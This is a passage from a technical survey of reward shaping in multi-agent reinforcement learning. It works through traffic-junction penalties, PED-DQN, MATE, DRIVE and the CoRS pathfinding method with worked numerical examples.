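Devlin's thesis warns that the γ in the shaping term must equal the γ the agent learns with. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) knowingly broke this rule when they trained up to eight agents to move items through a simulated factory. They used 1.0 in the shaping term and, in most experiments, 0.95 in the learning algorithm, and judged the practical effect negligible in their case. Their score is built largely from running counts, such as tasks finished and steps taken, so its change from one step to the next mostly reflects what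 happened in the latest step, and nothing later cancels it. Similarly, if m_B were minus the total waiting time at B so far, its plain difference would be minus B's current queue, and A would be penalised for the full harm.

### Counting only losses

With a penalty-only term, A does not get the penalties back later. If A releases, it loses 8 at time 0 for harming B and 4 at time 1 for harming C, a discounted total of −8 − 3.6 = −11.6. A's return from releasing is then −5.6, so A holds.

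The counterfactual difference from the previous section, with holding as the default, deters A while still counting gains. When B's queue clears, it returns to the length it would have had if A had held, so the clearing doesn't count as a gain. B's loss counts at time 1 and C's at time 2, for a total of −7.2 − 3.24 = −10.44. The penalty-only total is larger in magnitude only because it counts each loss one step earlier, and so discounts it by one less factor of 0.9 (11.6 × 0.9 = 10.44).

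The table gives the results for γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1. Holding is worth 2 in every row.

| Neighbour term | Discounted sum if A releases | Shaped return from releasing | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | Release |
| Potential-based | 0 | 6 | Release |
| Plain difference | −1.16 | 4.84 | Release |
| Penalty-only, one step earlier | −11.6 | −5.6 | Hold |
| Bonus-only, one step earlier | +10.44 | 16.44 | Release |
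| Counterfactual difference | −10.44 | −4.44 | Hold |

The penalty-only term does well here partly because each jam lasts only one step. If B's jam lasted ten steps, the penalty would still be 8, since performance falls only once. The counterfactual difference would include the 8 cars at every step and total about 47 after discounting.

It also misses harm that prevents a neighbour's queue from recovering. Suppose rush hour is ending and B's queue is about to shrink by 8 cars. If A releases 8 cars, they replace the ones that leave, and B's queue stays the same length. A therefore gets no penalty, although B has 8 more cars than if A had held them. The two-sided versions do give the two actions different rewards at that step, because they would credit A with the drop in B's queue if A held its cars.

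Harmless fluctuations cause the opposite error. If B's queue alternates between 0 and 6 cars, the penalty-only term penalises A by 6 in every cycle. If A sends extra traffic to hold the queue at 6, it incurs no penalty once the queue is constant. B is then worse off, with an average queue of 6 cars instead of 3. The term still rewards A for preventing B's recovery, because each recovery allows another penalised loss.

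Ignoring a neighbour's gains does less damage when the reference point is counterfactual, but A then gets no credit for helping B. If holding traffic for longer than the default left A with 1 more car and B with 5 fewer, the combined reward would rise by 4, but a penalty-only term would give A no reason to hold the traffic.

### Counting only gains

The bonus-only term gives A a worse incentive than no neighbour term would. A gains 8 when B's queue clears, even though A caused the queue, and another 4 when C recovers. A can repeat the cycle of releasing and then holding while the queues clear, gaining 8 from B each time before discounting.

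Single agents have learned loops of this kind. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded each time it touches the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

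Penalising the return part of a loop removes the net reward for repeating it. This is enough for the bicycle, because the original reward for reaching the goal remains, but not for a neighbour term. The two-sided difference stops A from gaining reward by harming its neighbour and then repairing the harm, but it also gives back nearly all of the penalty for the harm. Avoiding both problems requires a reference point that does not change with the neighbour's queue, which the counterfactual provides.

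### A charge equal to the harm

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) defines a Pigouvian tax as a charge per unit equal to the marginal external cost, the extra harm to others from one more unit of the activity. For a junction that either releases its traffic or holds it, the unit is one release and the charge is the total harm to B and C, which is 10.44 at γ = 0.9. The counterfactual difference with a weight of 1 equals this charge.

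A charge can be too low or too high. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a tax set below the external cost leaves part of the externality unpriced. At γ = 0.99, the plain difference leaves 99% of the externality unpriced. A charge that is too high deters actions whose benefit exceeds the harm they cause. If A's private advantage from releasing were 11 instead of 4, releasing would raise social welfare, because 11 exceeds the external cost of 10.44. The penalty-only term would still deter it, because it charges 11.6.

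In *The AI Layoff Trap*, even an imprecise tax brings a worthwhile gain, because firms can respond to a slightly higher cost by automating slightly fewer tasks. Junction A has only two actions, so its choice changes only when the charge exceeds 4. If A could vary the length of its green light, a small charge might shorten it a little.

The charge must also equal the harm to others, not the loss of social welfare, which is that harm minus A's own gain. Hua and colleagues base their tax on the welfare loss. Without discounting, A's charge is then 8 instead of 12, which is still enough to make A hold. But if A's private advantage were 8 and the harm still 12, the charge would be 4, and A would have a net gain of 4 from releasing. Subtracting the welfare loss counts A's own gain twice, once in its local reward and once as a reduction in the charge.

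A subsidy for the considerate action can create the same incentive as a tax on the harmful one. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a simulated agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal quickly, and the pollution it causes builds up and harms a second party. When the agent learned from its own rewards alone, the outcome was inefficient. With a simple subsidy, it increasingly took a cleaner detour early in each run, and less pollution built up. Adding 12 to A's reward for holding would have the same effect on its choice as subtracting 12 for releasing. B's drivers receive no compensation either way, because a training reward involves no actual money.

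In a network example in Devlin's thesis, a driver saves a little time while delaying others much more. Drivers choose between two routes, each passing through one congested town, where the delay is 10n for n drivers, and one slower town, where it is 50 + n. A new road through another town, with a delay of 10 + n, links the two congested towns. With six drivers split evenly between the original routes, each has a delay of 83. A driver who switches to the new road passes through both congested towns and cuts their own delay to 81. The switch adds 10 to the delay of each of the three drivers already using the second congested town and takes 1 off the delay of each of the two who remain in the slower town the driver left, so the others' total delay rises by 28. If all six keep choosing their own quickest route, they can settle at a delay of 92 each, up from 83 before the road opened. A charge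 of 28 would have stopped the first driver from switching.

### A shared objective that learners can still miss

If every agent puts a weight of 1 on the full performance of all the others, its shaped reward is

r̃_i = r_i + Σ_{j≠i} r_j

which is the sum of all local rewards and therefore the same for every agent. The counterfactual version ranks agent i's actions in the same order, for the same reason as difference rewards do. Both versions depend on including everyone the agent affects. If A's term covered only B, the charge at γ = 0.9 would be 7.2, and A would release whenever its private advantage was above that, even if the total harm was 10.44.

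*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* replaces each player's reward in the prisoner's dilemma with the sum of both players' rewards, which makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. It argues that researchers should report this as a change to the problem, not as a faster way to solve it. The equilibrium result depends on the payoffs. If both players get 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0, the joint totals are 6, 2 and 5, so a defector always raises the total by switching to cooperation. If mutual cooperation instead pays 4 each and mutual defection 3 each, the totals are 8, 6 and 5. Mutual cooperation is still best, but a player who switches alone from mutual defection lowers the total from 6 to 5. Mutual defection is then an equilibrium too, and learners that adjust one at a time can get stuck there even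 though their rewards are perfectly aligned.

Devlin and Kudenko measured how often this kind of failure happens in a small game with a shared reward. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a state where each agent picks one of two actions. Matching actions earn 10 and mismatched actions earn −10. Over 100 training runs, agents without shaping reached the best outcome 72% of the time. The safe option is attractive because trying to match has an expected reward above 9 only if the chance of a match is above 95%, and early in training the agents choose almost at random.

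Potential-based shaping can help at this point, because the objective is already right and the agents only have to find its best equilibrium. Devlin's thesis notes that designers can combine it with difference rewards. Devlin and Kudenko showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as giving the agents different initial value estimates, so it changes what they try first. The agents reached the best outcome in every run when the scores favoured matching, but never reached it when the scores favoured a mismatch, and settled on the safe option. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, and potential-based rewards cannot make it one. A separate group received fixed bonuses that were not potential-based. Those agents learned to mismatch, because the bonus of 30 for doing so outweighed the loss of 10.

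## Penalties built from what neighbours report

A counterfactual comparison needs a model of what B's queue would have been, and junction A may not have one. B can instead compute how its own situation has changed and send A the result. Methods that do this differ in what number B sends and how A adds it to its own reward.

### The niceness network

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained a "niceness network" to estimate how one agent's action changes another agent's future. It learns two forecasts of agent j's discounted return. V uses only what agent i observes, and Q also uses i's action. The niceness of the action is the difference:

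n(o_i, a_i) = Q(o_i, a_i) − V(o_i)

They checked the estimates in Coins, a two-player game in which a player earns 1 for collecting any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. Over 100 episodes, the average niceness of taking the other player's coin was −0.35, and that of every other kind of action was within 0.01 of zero. The estimate is probably much smaller than the actual loss of 2 because the forecast had already fallen by the time the player reached the coin, since the network also gave negative values to steps towards it.

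Eccles and colleagues used the measure to make agents reciprocate. An "imitator" loses reward in proportion to the squared difference between its own recent niceness and a selfish learner's. If the selfish learner does harm, the imitators do harm in return, and the selfish learner learns to stop. One selfish learner with four imitators reached good outcomes in two five-player games. When copies of that trained learner kept learning without imitators, they soon became selfish again.

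The method requires all players to have the same actions, observations and payoffs. Junctions in a line do not meet this condition because traffic flows only from junction A to junction B, so B could not harm A in return.

### PED-DQN: averaging the neighbours' errors

Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, aimed to maximise social welfare directly. Their method is called PED-DQN, where DQN stands for deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. At every training step, each agent k computes

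z_k = r_k + γ Q_k(o_k′, a_k′) − Q_k(o_k, a_k)

Here o_k is what agent k observes, a_k is its action, and the primes mark the next step. This is a temporal-difference error with Q-values in place of V. The forecast Q_k(o_k, a_k) already accounts for agent k's own action, so the report excludes much of that action's effect.

Agent k sends z_k to its peers, the agents that affect what it observes. Agent i averages the errors from its own set of peers K_i and adds the average to its local reward with a weight β:

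r̃_i = r_i + β × (1/|K_i|) × (sum of z_k over the peers in K_i)

The term is two-sided.

Each agent has two networks. The action network learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The mission network learns from the local reward alone and supplies the Q-values for z_k. If one network did both jobs, B's forecast would include the errors A had sent it, and B's reports to A would partly reflect A's own losses. Hostallero and colleagues found that a one-network version did worse, and suggest that a bad report early in training could distort reports for the rest of training.

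The mission network learns faster than the action network, so that the forecasts keep up with changes in behaviour. Training begins with a warm-up period on local rewards alone. After training, each agent needs only its action network and exchanges no reports.

### A worked prisoner's dilemma

In Hostallero and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The game has a single state, so the value of the future cancels out of agent 2's error, leaving agent 2's payoff minus the payoff it usually gets for the action it took. Once both agents usually cooperate, that usual payoff is 3 if agent 2 cooperates and 4 if it defects.

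The table shows agent 1's shaped payoff, calculated with a weight of 1 and exact forecasts. The last column shows the values that Hostallero and colleagues obtained from training.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's error | Shaped payoff | Value from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 | 3.11 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 1 | 1.11 |
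| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | −2 | −1.90 |

The payoff for defecting on a cooperator drops from 4 to 1.11, well below the 3.11 for cooperating. Cooperation is also better against a defector, with a payoff of 0.10 compared with −1.90 for defecting. The agents in the experiment preferred defection early in training and later switched to cooperation. Independent learners settled on defection.

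### Eight agents on a ring

Hostallero and colleagues also tested PED-DQN on a small network, a ring of eight agents. Each agent holds some gems and has a target number to reach. At each step it can share gems with its two neighbours, open itself to receive them, or close. Its reward is minus the distance from its target, and each gem that moves lowers the sender's and the receiver's rewards by 1. The ring holds exactly enough gems for every agent to reach its target. An independent learner that has reached its target has no reason to let gems pass through, so it can cut off agents further along.

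Across five or six training runs per method, PED-DQN earned clearly more reward than any other method. The one-network version did about as well as QMIX, which trains all the agents centrally on a joint reward. Agents trained with QMIX got close to their targets but gave too little weight to the cost of moving gems.

In a sweep of β from 0 to 1.5, small weights did worse and values above 1 brought no significant improvement. Each agent on the ring averages over two peers, so β = 1 counts each neighbour's error at half its size. Counting it in full would take β = 2, which the sweep did not reach. Averaging weakens the penalty more at a junction with four neighbours. If only B suffers, β = 1 turns a loss of 8 cars into a penalty of 2, which is less than the 4 that A gains by releasing its traffic.

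Agents did best with both immediate neighbours as peers. They did worse with only the left neighbour, and also when the agents two links away were added. Hostallero and colleagues explain that one peer gives too little information and that an agent has trouble connecting its actions with errors from agents outside its view. But adding the more distant agents also cut each immediate neighbour's share of the average from a half to a quarter, so the experiment can't separate the effects of distance and dilution.

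In another variant, agents sent their immediate rewards instead of their errors, and performance got worse after the first quarter of training. Hostallero and colleagues attribute this to the immediate negative reward for moving gems, since the benefit of a gem reaching the right agent comes later. An error includes a forecast of that benefit, which offsets the negative reward.

### What the errors add up to

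The explanation from the ring concerns learning, because rewards and errors create the same long-run incentive under ideal conditions. To see why, write the neighbour's temporal-difference error as

δ_k(t) = r_k(t) + [γ V_k(s(t+1)) − V_k(s(t))]

The bracket is a potential-based term, with the neighbour's value estimate as the score. Over a complete run, its discounted sum is −V_k(s(0)), as for any term of this form. Therefore

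sum of γ^t δ_k(t) = sum of γ^t r_k(t) − V_k(s(0))

The intermediate forecasts cancel, so the errors add up to the neighbour's actual return minus the return it forecast at the start. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) uses the same cancellation to estimate how good an agent's own actions are. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states the result for a complete episode with the value estimate's parameters held fixed.

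A cannot change a forecast that B made before A acted, so if the weight is 1, the difference between A's actions includes the whole difference in B's return. The plain difference in performance retained only 10% of the harm at γ = 0.9, because B's recovery offset the rest. With temporal-difference errors, the recovery cancels only the forecast, and B's reward of −8 remains in the sum.

The forecast does not have to be accurate. Suppose B's estimate is 0 at time 0, A releases its traffic, and B loses 8 at time 1 and nothing after that. The table shows B's errors for three estimates at time 1, with γ = 0.9.

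| B's estimate at time 1 | Error at time 0 | Error at time 1 | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 (correct) | −7.2 | 0 | −7.2 |
| 0 (approaching cars missed) | 0 | −8 | −7.2 |
| −20 (far too low) | −18 | +12 | −7.2 |

Better estimates move the penalty closer to the action that caused it, which makes learning easier, but they don't change its total. With a weight of 1 on B's errors, releasing is worth 6 − 7.2 = −1.2 to A and holding is worth 2, so A holds. If A were also penalised in full for C's errors, the total penalty would be 10.44, the same as with the counterfactual difference. PED-DQN leaves out C's errors when an agent's peers are only its immediate neighbours.

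The sum is exact only if B uses the same estimate at the end of one step and the start of the next. Suppose B's estimate for time 1 is 0 when B computes the first error, and training corrects the estimate to −8 before B computes the second. Both errors are then 0, and the harm disappears from the sum. If the estimate instead moves from −8 to 0, the errors total −14.4, twice the harm. Real updates are much smaller, but PED-DQN stores each report and trains on it later without recomputing it, so it mixes errors from older and newer estimates.

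The published algorithm also departs slightly from the definition of z_k. It values the next step at the action that is best for the neighbour's local reward, even if the neighbour will choose a different action to spare others. If the estimates are accurate, the reward B gives up to spare C therefore doesn't count as a loss in B's report to A. This seems reasonable, since A did not cause that loss.

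When the estimates are fixed, sharing raw rewards and sharing errors differ only by the forecast at the start, so both rank A's policies in the same order. The decline on the ring therefore probably came from how the agents learned. In a second game, where rewards came only at the end, agents that shared raw rewards found a good solution, but more slowly than PED-DQN.

### Harm that becomes the forecast

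B's forecast comes to include any harm that A does regularly. Once A's behaviour is stable and the forecast is accurate, B's reports therefore average zero, however much harm A does.

The harm shows up only when A departs from its usual behaviour. PED-DQN produces these departures by choosing a random action with a small probability. If that probability is 10% and A has two actions, an agent that otherwise always releases will hold its traffic on 5% of steps. B's forecast is then −7.2 × 0.95 = −6.84, so a release produces an error of −0.36 and a hold produces +6.84. The two errors still differ by the full 7.2, but A gets the informative report only once in 20 steps on average.

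Some harm takes longer to undo. If B's queue began to shrink only after A had held its traffic three times in a row, random choice at this rate would produce such a sequence about once in 8,000 attempts. If exploration ends before A has learned to hold, the reports no longer contain any information about the harm. A fast mission network also has a drawback here, because regular harm becomes part of the forecast sooner.

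The prisoner's dilemma shows why the reports must include gains. Suppose both agents always defect. Agent 2's usual payoff is 1, its error is 0, and agent 1's shaped payoff is 1. If agent 1 cooperates once by chance, agent 2 gets 4 and reports an error of +3. Agent 1's shaped payoff is then 0 + 3 = 3, so it learns to cooperate. If agents reported only losses, agent 1 would get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and mutual defection would continue.

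### Whether non-zero errors bias the objective

Yi and colleagues object that temporal-difference errors in deep reinforcement learning rarely converge to zero, and that PED-DQN therefore still biases the objective. They do not test this claim or compare their own method with PED-DQN.

In the second game studied by Hostallero and colleagues, predators move on a 10 × 10 grid, and at least three must be around a prey to capture it. Each predator's reward combines a shared part for captures with an individual part for the energy it has left. In one version, capturing a few prey can yield a lower reward than saving energy, although capturing many yields the highest. A plot for this version shows the average report tending towards zero during training and the shaped rewards approaching the local rewards. Hostallero and colleagues note similar behaviour in their other environments but have no proof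 of convergence.

The plot contradicts the premise of the objection, at least for averages. It does not show that the agents found a good policy, because accurate forecasts also bring the average report to zero when everyone defects. The number of captures is better evidence. PED-DQN agents learned to capture as many prey as possible, independent learners saved their energy, and QMIX agents compromised between the two.

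The method depends on non-zero errors, so the objection is also wrong to treat every one as a source of bias. If agent 2's error were zero after every action, agent 1 would have no reason to cooperate. Inaccurate estimates do no lasting damage if they stay fixed, because the errors still add up to the neighbour's return minus a constant. Bias can enter when the estimates change during training, as in the example where the harm disappeared or doubled.

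PED-DQN changes each agent's objective more predictably. With fixed estimates, agent i maximises its own return plus β times the average return of its peers. On the ring with β = 1, a neighbour's loss counts half as much as the agent's own, and a loss two links away does not count. This objective differs from social welfare even if every report is perfect.

### MATE: a token of fixed size

Phan and colleagues first presented MATE (mutual acknowledgment token exchange) in 2022. Its agents exchange tokens of a fixed size x, so they reveal neither their rewards nor their value estimates. An agent whose temporal-difference error is zero or positive sends a token to every neighbour as a request. Each neighbour adds x to its own reward and recomputes its error. The neighbour answers with +x if the new error is zero or positive, and with −x otherwise.

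The agent's shaped reward is its local reward, plus x if it received at least one request, plus the lowest of the answers to its own request. Phan and colleagues use the lowest answer so that the answers of several satisfied neighbours can't offset the answer of one that is worse off.

Whether this deters harm depends on the size of the token, x. Suppose A and B both forecast that A will hold its traffic. If A holds, B sends A a token and accepts A's, so A's shaped reward is 2 + 2x. If A releases, B's error is −7.2, so B sends no token and rejects A's, leaving A with a shaped reward of 6 − x. Holding is better for A only if x is above 4/3, so the default token of 1 is too small. A rejection also lowers A's reward by the same amount whether B lost 8 cars or 80. But a token of 7.2 or more would offset B's loss, and B would accept the release. Phan and colleagues warn that large tokens may let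 agents "bribe" others.

MATE worked well with a token of 1 in the games tested, provided that agents used the temporal-difference error to judge their situation. In Harvest, 12 agents collect apples that grow back more slowly when fewer are left, and agents can temporarily disable one another. Several other methods improved at first and then declined, as agents became more aggressive and tried to harvest alone. MATE maintained its level of cooperation until the end of training.

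Later work has tried to remove the fixed token. *MEDIATE* (2024) calls having to set it in advance a central limitation of MATE. *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) lets agents share how much their situation has improved and penalise themselves for inequality. This method learned faster than MATE in a four-agent environment and did better on several other measures.

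### DRIVE: exchanging reward differences

Altmann and colleagues replace the token with a difference between two agents' rewards. In their method, DRIVE ("dynamic reward incentives for variable exchange"), the agents exchange messages in two phases at each step.

1. Agent i computes its temporal-difference error. If the error is zero or positive, it sends its current reward r_i to all its neighbours as a request.
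2. Each neighbour j subtracts that reward from r̄_j, its own average reward in the current round of training, and sends back the difference r̄_j − r_i.

Agent i then adds the lowest response it received and subtracts the lowest response it sent:

r̃_i = r_i + min over j of (r̄_j − r_i) − min over k of (r̄_i − r_k)

The index j runs over the neighbours that answered agent i, and k runs over the neighbours that agent i answered. If either group is empty, its part of the formula is zero.

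Altmann and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each agent −1 and mutual defection −2. A lone defector gets 0, the "temptation" payoff, and the cooperator gets −3, the "sucker" payoff. Suppose one agent has defected on a cooperator for a long time. The defector sends its reward of 0, and the cooperator, whose average is −3, responds with −3 − 0 = −3. The temptation and sucker payoffs are then swapped, because the defector adds this response to its reward and gets −3, while the cooperator subtracts it and gets 0.

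When both agents behave alike for long enough, their averages match their current rewards, so the differences are zero. An agent facing a cooperator then gets −1 for cooperating and −3 for defecting. An agent facing a defector gets 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Cooperation is the better choice in both cases, and Altmann and colleagues prove that this holds for every prisoner's dilemma. The proof assumes that agents report truthfully, and it does not guarantee that they will learn to follow these incentives.

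The proof sets the cooperating neighbour's average equal to the sucker payoff, so the full swap happens only once the average has fallen that far. After a long period of mutual cooperation, the average is still close to −1, and a first defection brings a response of about −1. This leaves the defector with about −1, almost exactly what it would have got by cooperating. The immediate penalty grows only as continued defection pulls the neighbour's average down.

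The min rule prevents one neighbour's loss from being diluted by averaging. If a defector receives responses of −3, 0, 0 and 0, it loses 3, whereas an average would take away only 0.75. But the rule does not add up harm to several neighbours. If three neighbours each respond with −3, the defector still loses only 3 while each neighbour gains 3, so the total shaped reward of the four agents rises by 6. The exchange is always a pure transfer only when there are two agents.

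Altmann and colleagues extend their proof to networks where each pair of linked agents plays its own prisoner's dilemma, provided the agents run a separate exchange on each link. The algorithm in their experiments instead combines the neighbours through the min rule, so the extension does not directly cover it.

### When the scale of the rewards changes

Under DRIVE, cooperation remains the better choice if every reward r becomes c × r + b, where c is positive and b and c are the same for all agents. The constant b cancels out of each difference between rewards, and c multiplies the difference by the same factor as the rewards, so the shaped reward also becomes c times its old value plus b. For more complex games, Altmann and colleagues prove that such changes don't affect the learning updates if the agents also rescale their returns to a standard mean and spread in each round of training.

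A fixed token has no such protection. Writing R and P for the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and T and S for temptation and sucker, MATE needs a token of at least

max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

In the game above, this is max(1, 1/3) = 1. If all payoffs grow tenfold, the required token is 10, and a token of 1 no longer ensures cooperation.

The proof of invariance covers only changes that affect all agents equally. If a faulty detector doubled B's count of waiting cars but left A's unchanged, B's average would look worse and its responses to A would become more negative.

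Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with 12. With unchanged rewards, agents trained with DRIVE and MATE cooperated most in both Coins games and in Harvest. DRIVE was slightly ahead of MATE in four-agent Coins and slightly behind it in Harvest.

The gap widened when the experimenters changed the size of the rewards during training. They used four schedules, including a steady rise to five times the original size and a decay to about 2% of it. DRIVE's results barely changed under three of them. Under the fourth, rewards oscillated and at times almost vanished, which caused brief dips in cooperation. MATE withstood only the steady rise in Harvest, and in some other cases it did worse than learners with no incentives at all. MATE's token stayed at 1 throughout, so these results show only how it performs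 without retuning.

These games don't closely resemble a fixed network. In Coins, every agent exchanges messages with every other agent, and in Harvest, an agent's neighbours are the agents it can currently see.

### A gap in rewards does not show who caused it

DRIVE compares one agent's reward with another's, but junctions can have very different rewards for reasons unrelated to their neighbours' behaviour. Suppose A, on a quiet street, usually has 10 cars waiting, while B, on a main road, averages 20. If A holds its traffic, its reward is −8 and B responds with −12. If A releases its traffic, its reward is −4 and B responds with −16. The sum is −20 in both cases.

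When an agent sends a request and receives responses, its own reward cancels out, so its reward plus the lowest response equals the lowest average among the neighbours that answered. Ignoring the effect of requests it receives, the agent therefore learns only to raise the average of its worst-off neighbour.

A still has some incentive not to lengthen B's queue. After 100 steps, 8 extra cars lower B's average by about 0.08, and A's shaped reward falls by the same amount on later steps while B's average stays lower. But most of the gap between A and B comes from the main road, and A cannot close that part. The error is reversed if B is normally the quieter junction. An average of −5 from B would raise A's reward to −5 even while A was making B's queue longer.

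In Coins and Harvest, all agents have the same abilities and opportunities, so a lasting gap in rewards is fairly good evidence that one agent is exploiting another. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes similar agents. PED-DQN handles the main road case better because B compares its results with its own forecast, which already includes the usual traffic.

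## Penalties the agent works out for itself

PED-DQN, MATE and DRIVE depend on numbers that neighbours send, so a late or false report distorts the penalty. An agent that can calculate its neighbours' rewards doesn't need reports. Warehouse robots often share one reward rule, so a robot that knows its neighbour's position and destination can compute how much a given move would reduce that neighbour's reward.

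### The best move left to a neighbour

*Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* does this with a method called CoRS, for robots that cross a grid map to separate goals. At each step, a robot moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Its reward is −0.070 for moving towards its goal, −0.075 for moving away from the goal or waiting anywhere else, 0 for waiting on the goal, and −0.5 for a collision.

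CoRS computes robot i's shaped reward in three steps.

1. Take robot i's action as given, go through the five actions open to a neighbour j, and find the highest immediate reward that j could get.
2. Do the same for every neighbour and average the results. Here a neighbour is any robot within two cells, counted along the grid, because only these robots can collide with i in one step.
3. Mix the average with robot i's own reward.

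r̃_i = (1 − α) r_i + α × (1/|N_i|) × Σ_j max over a_j of r_j(s_i, a_i, a_j)

N_i is the set of neighbours, and α is a mixing weight, not the spatial discount factor. A robot with α = 0 is trained only for its own benefit, and one with α = 1 only for its neighbours' benefit. The calculation takes place only during training, in a simulator that has every robot's goal. CoRS doesn't subtract what the neighbour could have got under a default action, but as with difference rewards, subtracting this would not change how the robot ranks its actions at any one step.

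In the paper's example, robot 1 has two equally short routes, one starting with a move up and the other with a move right. Robot 2 wants to move right. If robot 1 goes right, robot 2 can do so too and get −0.070. If robot 1 goes up, robot 2's move right would cause a collision, and the best it can get is −0.075. With α = ½, robot 1's shaped rewards are

right: ½ × (−0.070) + ½ × (−0.070) = −0.070

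up: ½ × (−0.070) + ½ × (−0.075) = −0.0725

so it goes right. The paper's table prints −0.140 and −0.145, which are the sums before halving. The order is the same.

The effect can be larger over a whole journey. In a second example, both robots are three moves from their goals, and if robot 1 takes the wrong route, robot 2 has to wait once and arrives a step late. Without discounting, robot 1's total falls from −0.21 to −0.2475, a drop of half the 0.075 penalty for the wait. The drop is this large only if the robots remain neighbours until robot 2 arrives. If they part straight after the blocked move, robot 1 loses only 0.0025.

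### Why CoRS takes the maximum

A simpler design would average the rewards that neighbours actually receive, but these depend heavily on what the neighbours do. In another of the paper's examples, robot 1 makes the best possible move. Robot 2 then receives −0.070 if it also moves well and −0.5 if it runs into robot 1. Suppose robot 2 makes the bad move one time in ten, whatever robot 1 does. Robot 1 would have to try each of two actions about 5,300 times to detect a difference of 0.005 between them at two standard errors. The maximum is calculated as if robot 2 always moves well, so one try of each action is enough. When ten robots trained on a 10 × 10 map, the maximum also gave a much lower training loss than the plain average.

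In its exact form, the method would search for the joint action of all the other robots that gives them the highest average reward. Each robot has five actions, so n robots have up to 5^n joint actions. A search limited to neighbours could still require 5¹², or about 244 million, checks, because twelve cells lie within two steps of a robot and each could hold a neighbour. CoRS considers one neighbour at a time, which reduces this to 12 × 5 = 60 checks but misses competition between neighbours. Suppose robot 1's move leaves two neighbours with only one useful cell between them, so one will have to wait. CoRS counts no loss, because each neighbour could take the cell if the other were not there.

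Using the maximum also leaves out harm to a neighbour that responds badly. In the first example, two of robot 2's five actions cause a collision if robot 1 goes right, and three do if robot 1 goes up. If robot 2 chose at random, its average reward would be −0.244 when robot 1 goes right and −0.330 when it goes up. The difference of 0.086 is about 17 times the 0.005 that CoRS counts. Unlike a robot that is still learning, a faulty one may always respond badly. Robot 1's own reward accounts for part of this harm, because robot 1 is also penalised for a collision with robot 2. But it isn't penalised if robot 2 runs into a wall or a third robot while getting out of the way.

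### What the theorem covers

*Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* proves that with α = ½, the actions that are best under the shaped rewards also maximise the total reward. The proof treats all the other robots as cooperating fully with one another and combines them into one virtual robot that receives their average reward. It also assumes that every move, and every wait away from the goal, carries the same penalty, that a collision carries a larger one, and that no robot reaches its goal during the interaction.

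These assumptions leave little to prove, because they give all collision-free paths of the same duration the same total reward, so the best joint behaviour is to avoid collisions. A selfish robot would do that too, since it is penalised for its own collisions. The theorem doesn't cover the choice in the two-robot example, which depends on the difference between −0.070 and −0.075, because the first assumption removes that difference. The paper acknowledges that real robots may not cooperate as fully as the virtual one, and it doesn't claim that ½ is the best weight in general.

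Tuning produced a much lower weight, α = 0.1675, so a robot's own reward counts about five times as much as its neighbours' average. If it has four neighbours, its own delay counts about twenty times as much as a delay to one of them.

### Tests with up to 128 robots

The paper added CoRS to DHC, a planner from *Distributed Heuristic Multi-Agent Path Finding with Communication* (Ma, Luo and Ma, 2021) in which each robot exchanges messages with its two nearest neighbours. The tests used 200 cases for each map size and number of robots, with obstacles on 30% of the cells.

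CoRS made the largest difference on crowded maps. The success rate rose from 64% to 89% with 64 robots on a 40 × 40 map, and from 40% to 83% with 128 robots on an 80 × 80 map. Gaps this large in 200 cases are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests compared single trained policies, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

The average number of steps also fell in every setting, but the comparison looks weaker next to figures for DHC from earlier papers.

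| Map and robots | DHC, earlier papers | DHC, CoRS tests | DHC with CoRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40, 4 robots | 52.3 | 64.2 | 50.4 |
| 40 × 40, 16 robots | 79.6 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
| 40 × 40, 64 robots | 147.3 | 179.7 | 151.0 |
| 80 × 80, 4 robots | 96.7 | 114.7 | 92.1 |
| 80 × 80, 64 robots | 163.5 | 183.4 | 153.1 |
| 80 × 80, 128 robots | 213.2 | 213.8 | 193.5 |

With 4 robots on the smaller map, CoRS saves about 14 steps compared with the DHC baseline in the CoRS paper's own tests, but only 2 compared with Ma and colleagues' published result. With 64 robots on that map, it is slightly worse than the published result. CoRS beats the published results in 9 of the 11 settings tested, and its 20-step gain with 128 robots holds against both baselines.

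Other changes may also have contributed. DHC's original reward is −0.075 for every move, so the slightly better reward for moving towards the goal is new. The CoRS policy was fine-tuned several times while its weight was being adjusted.

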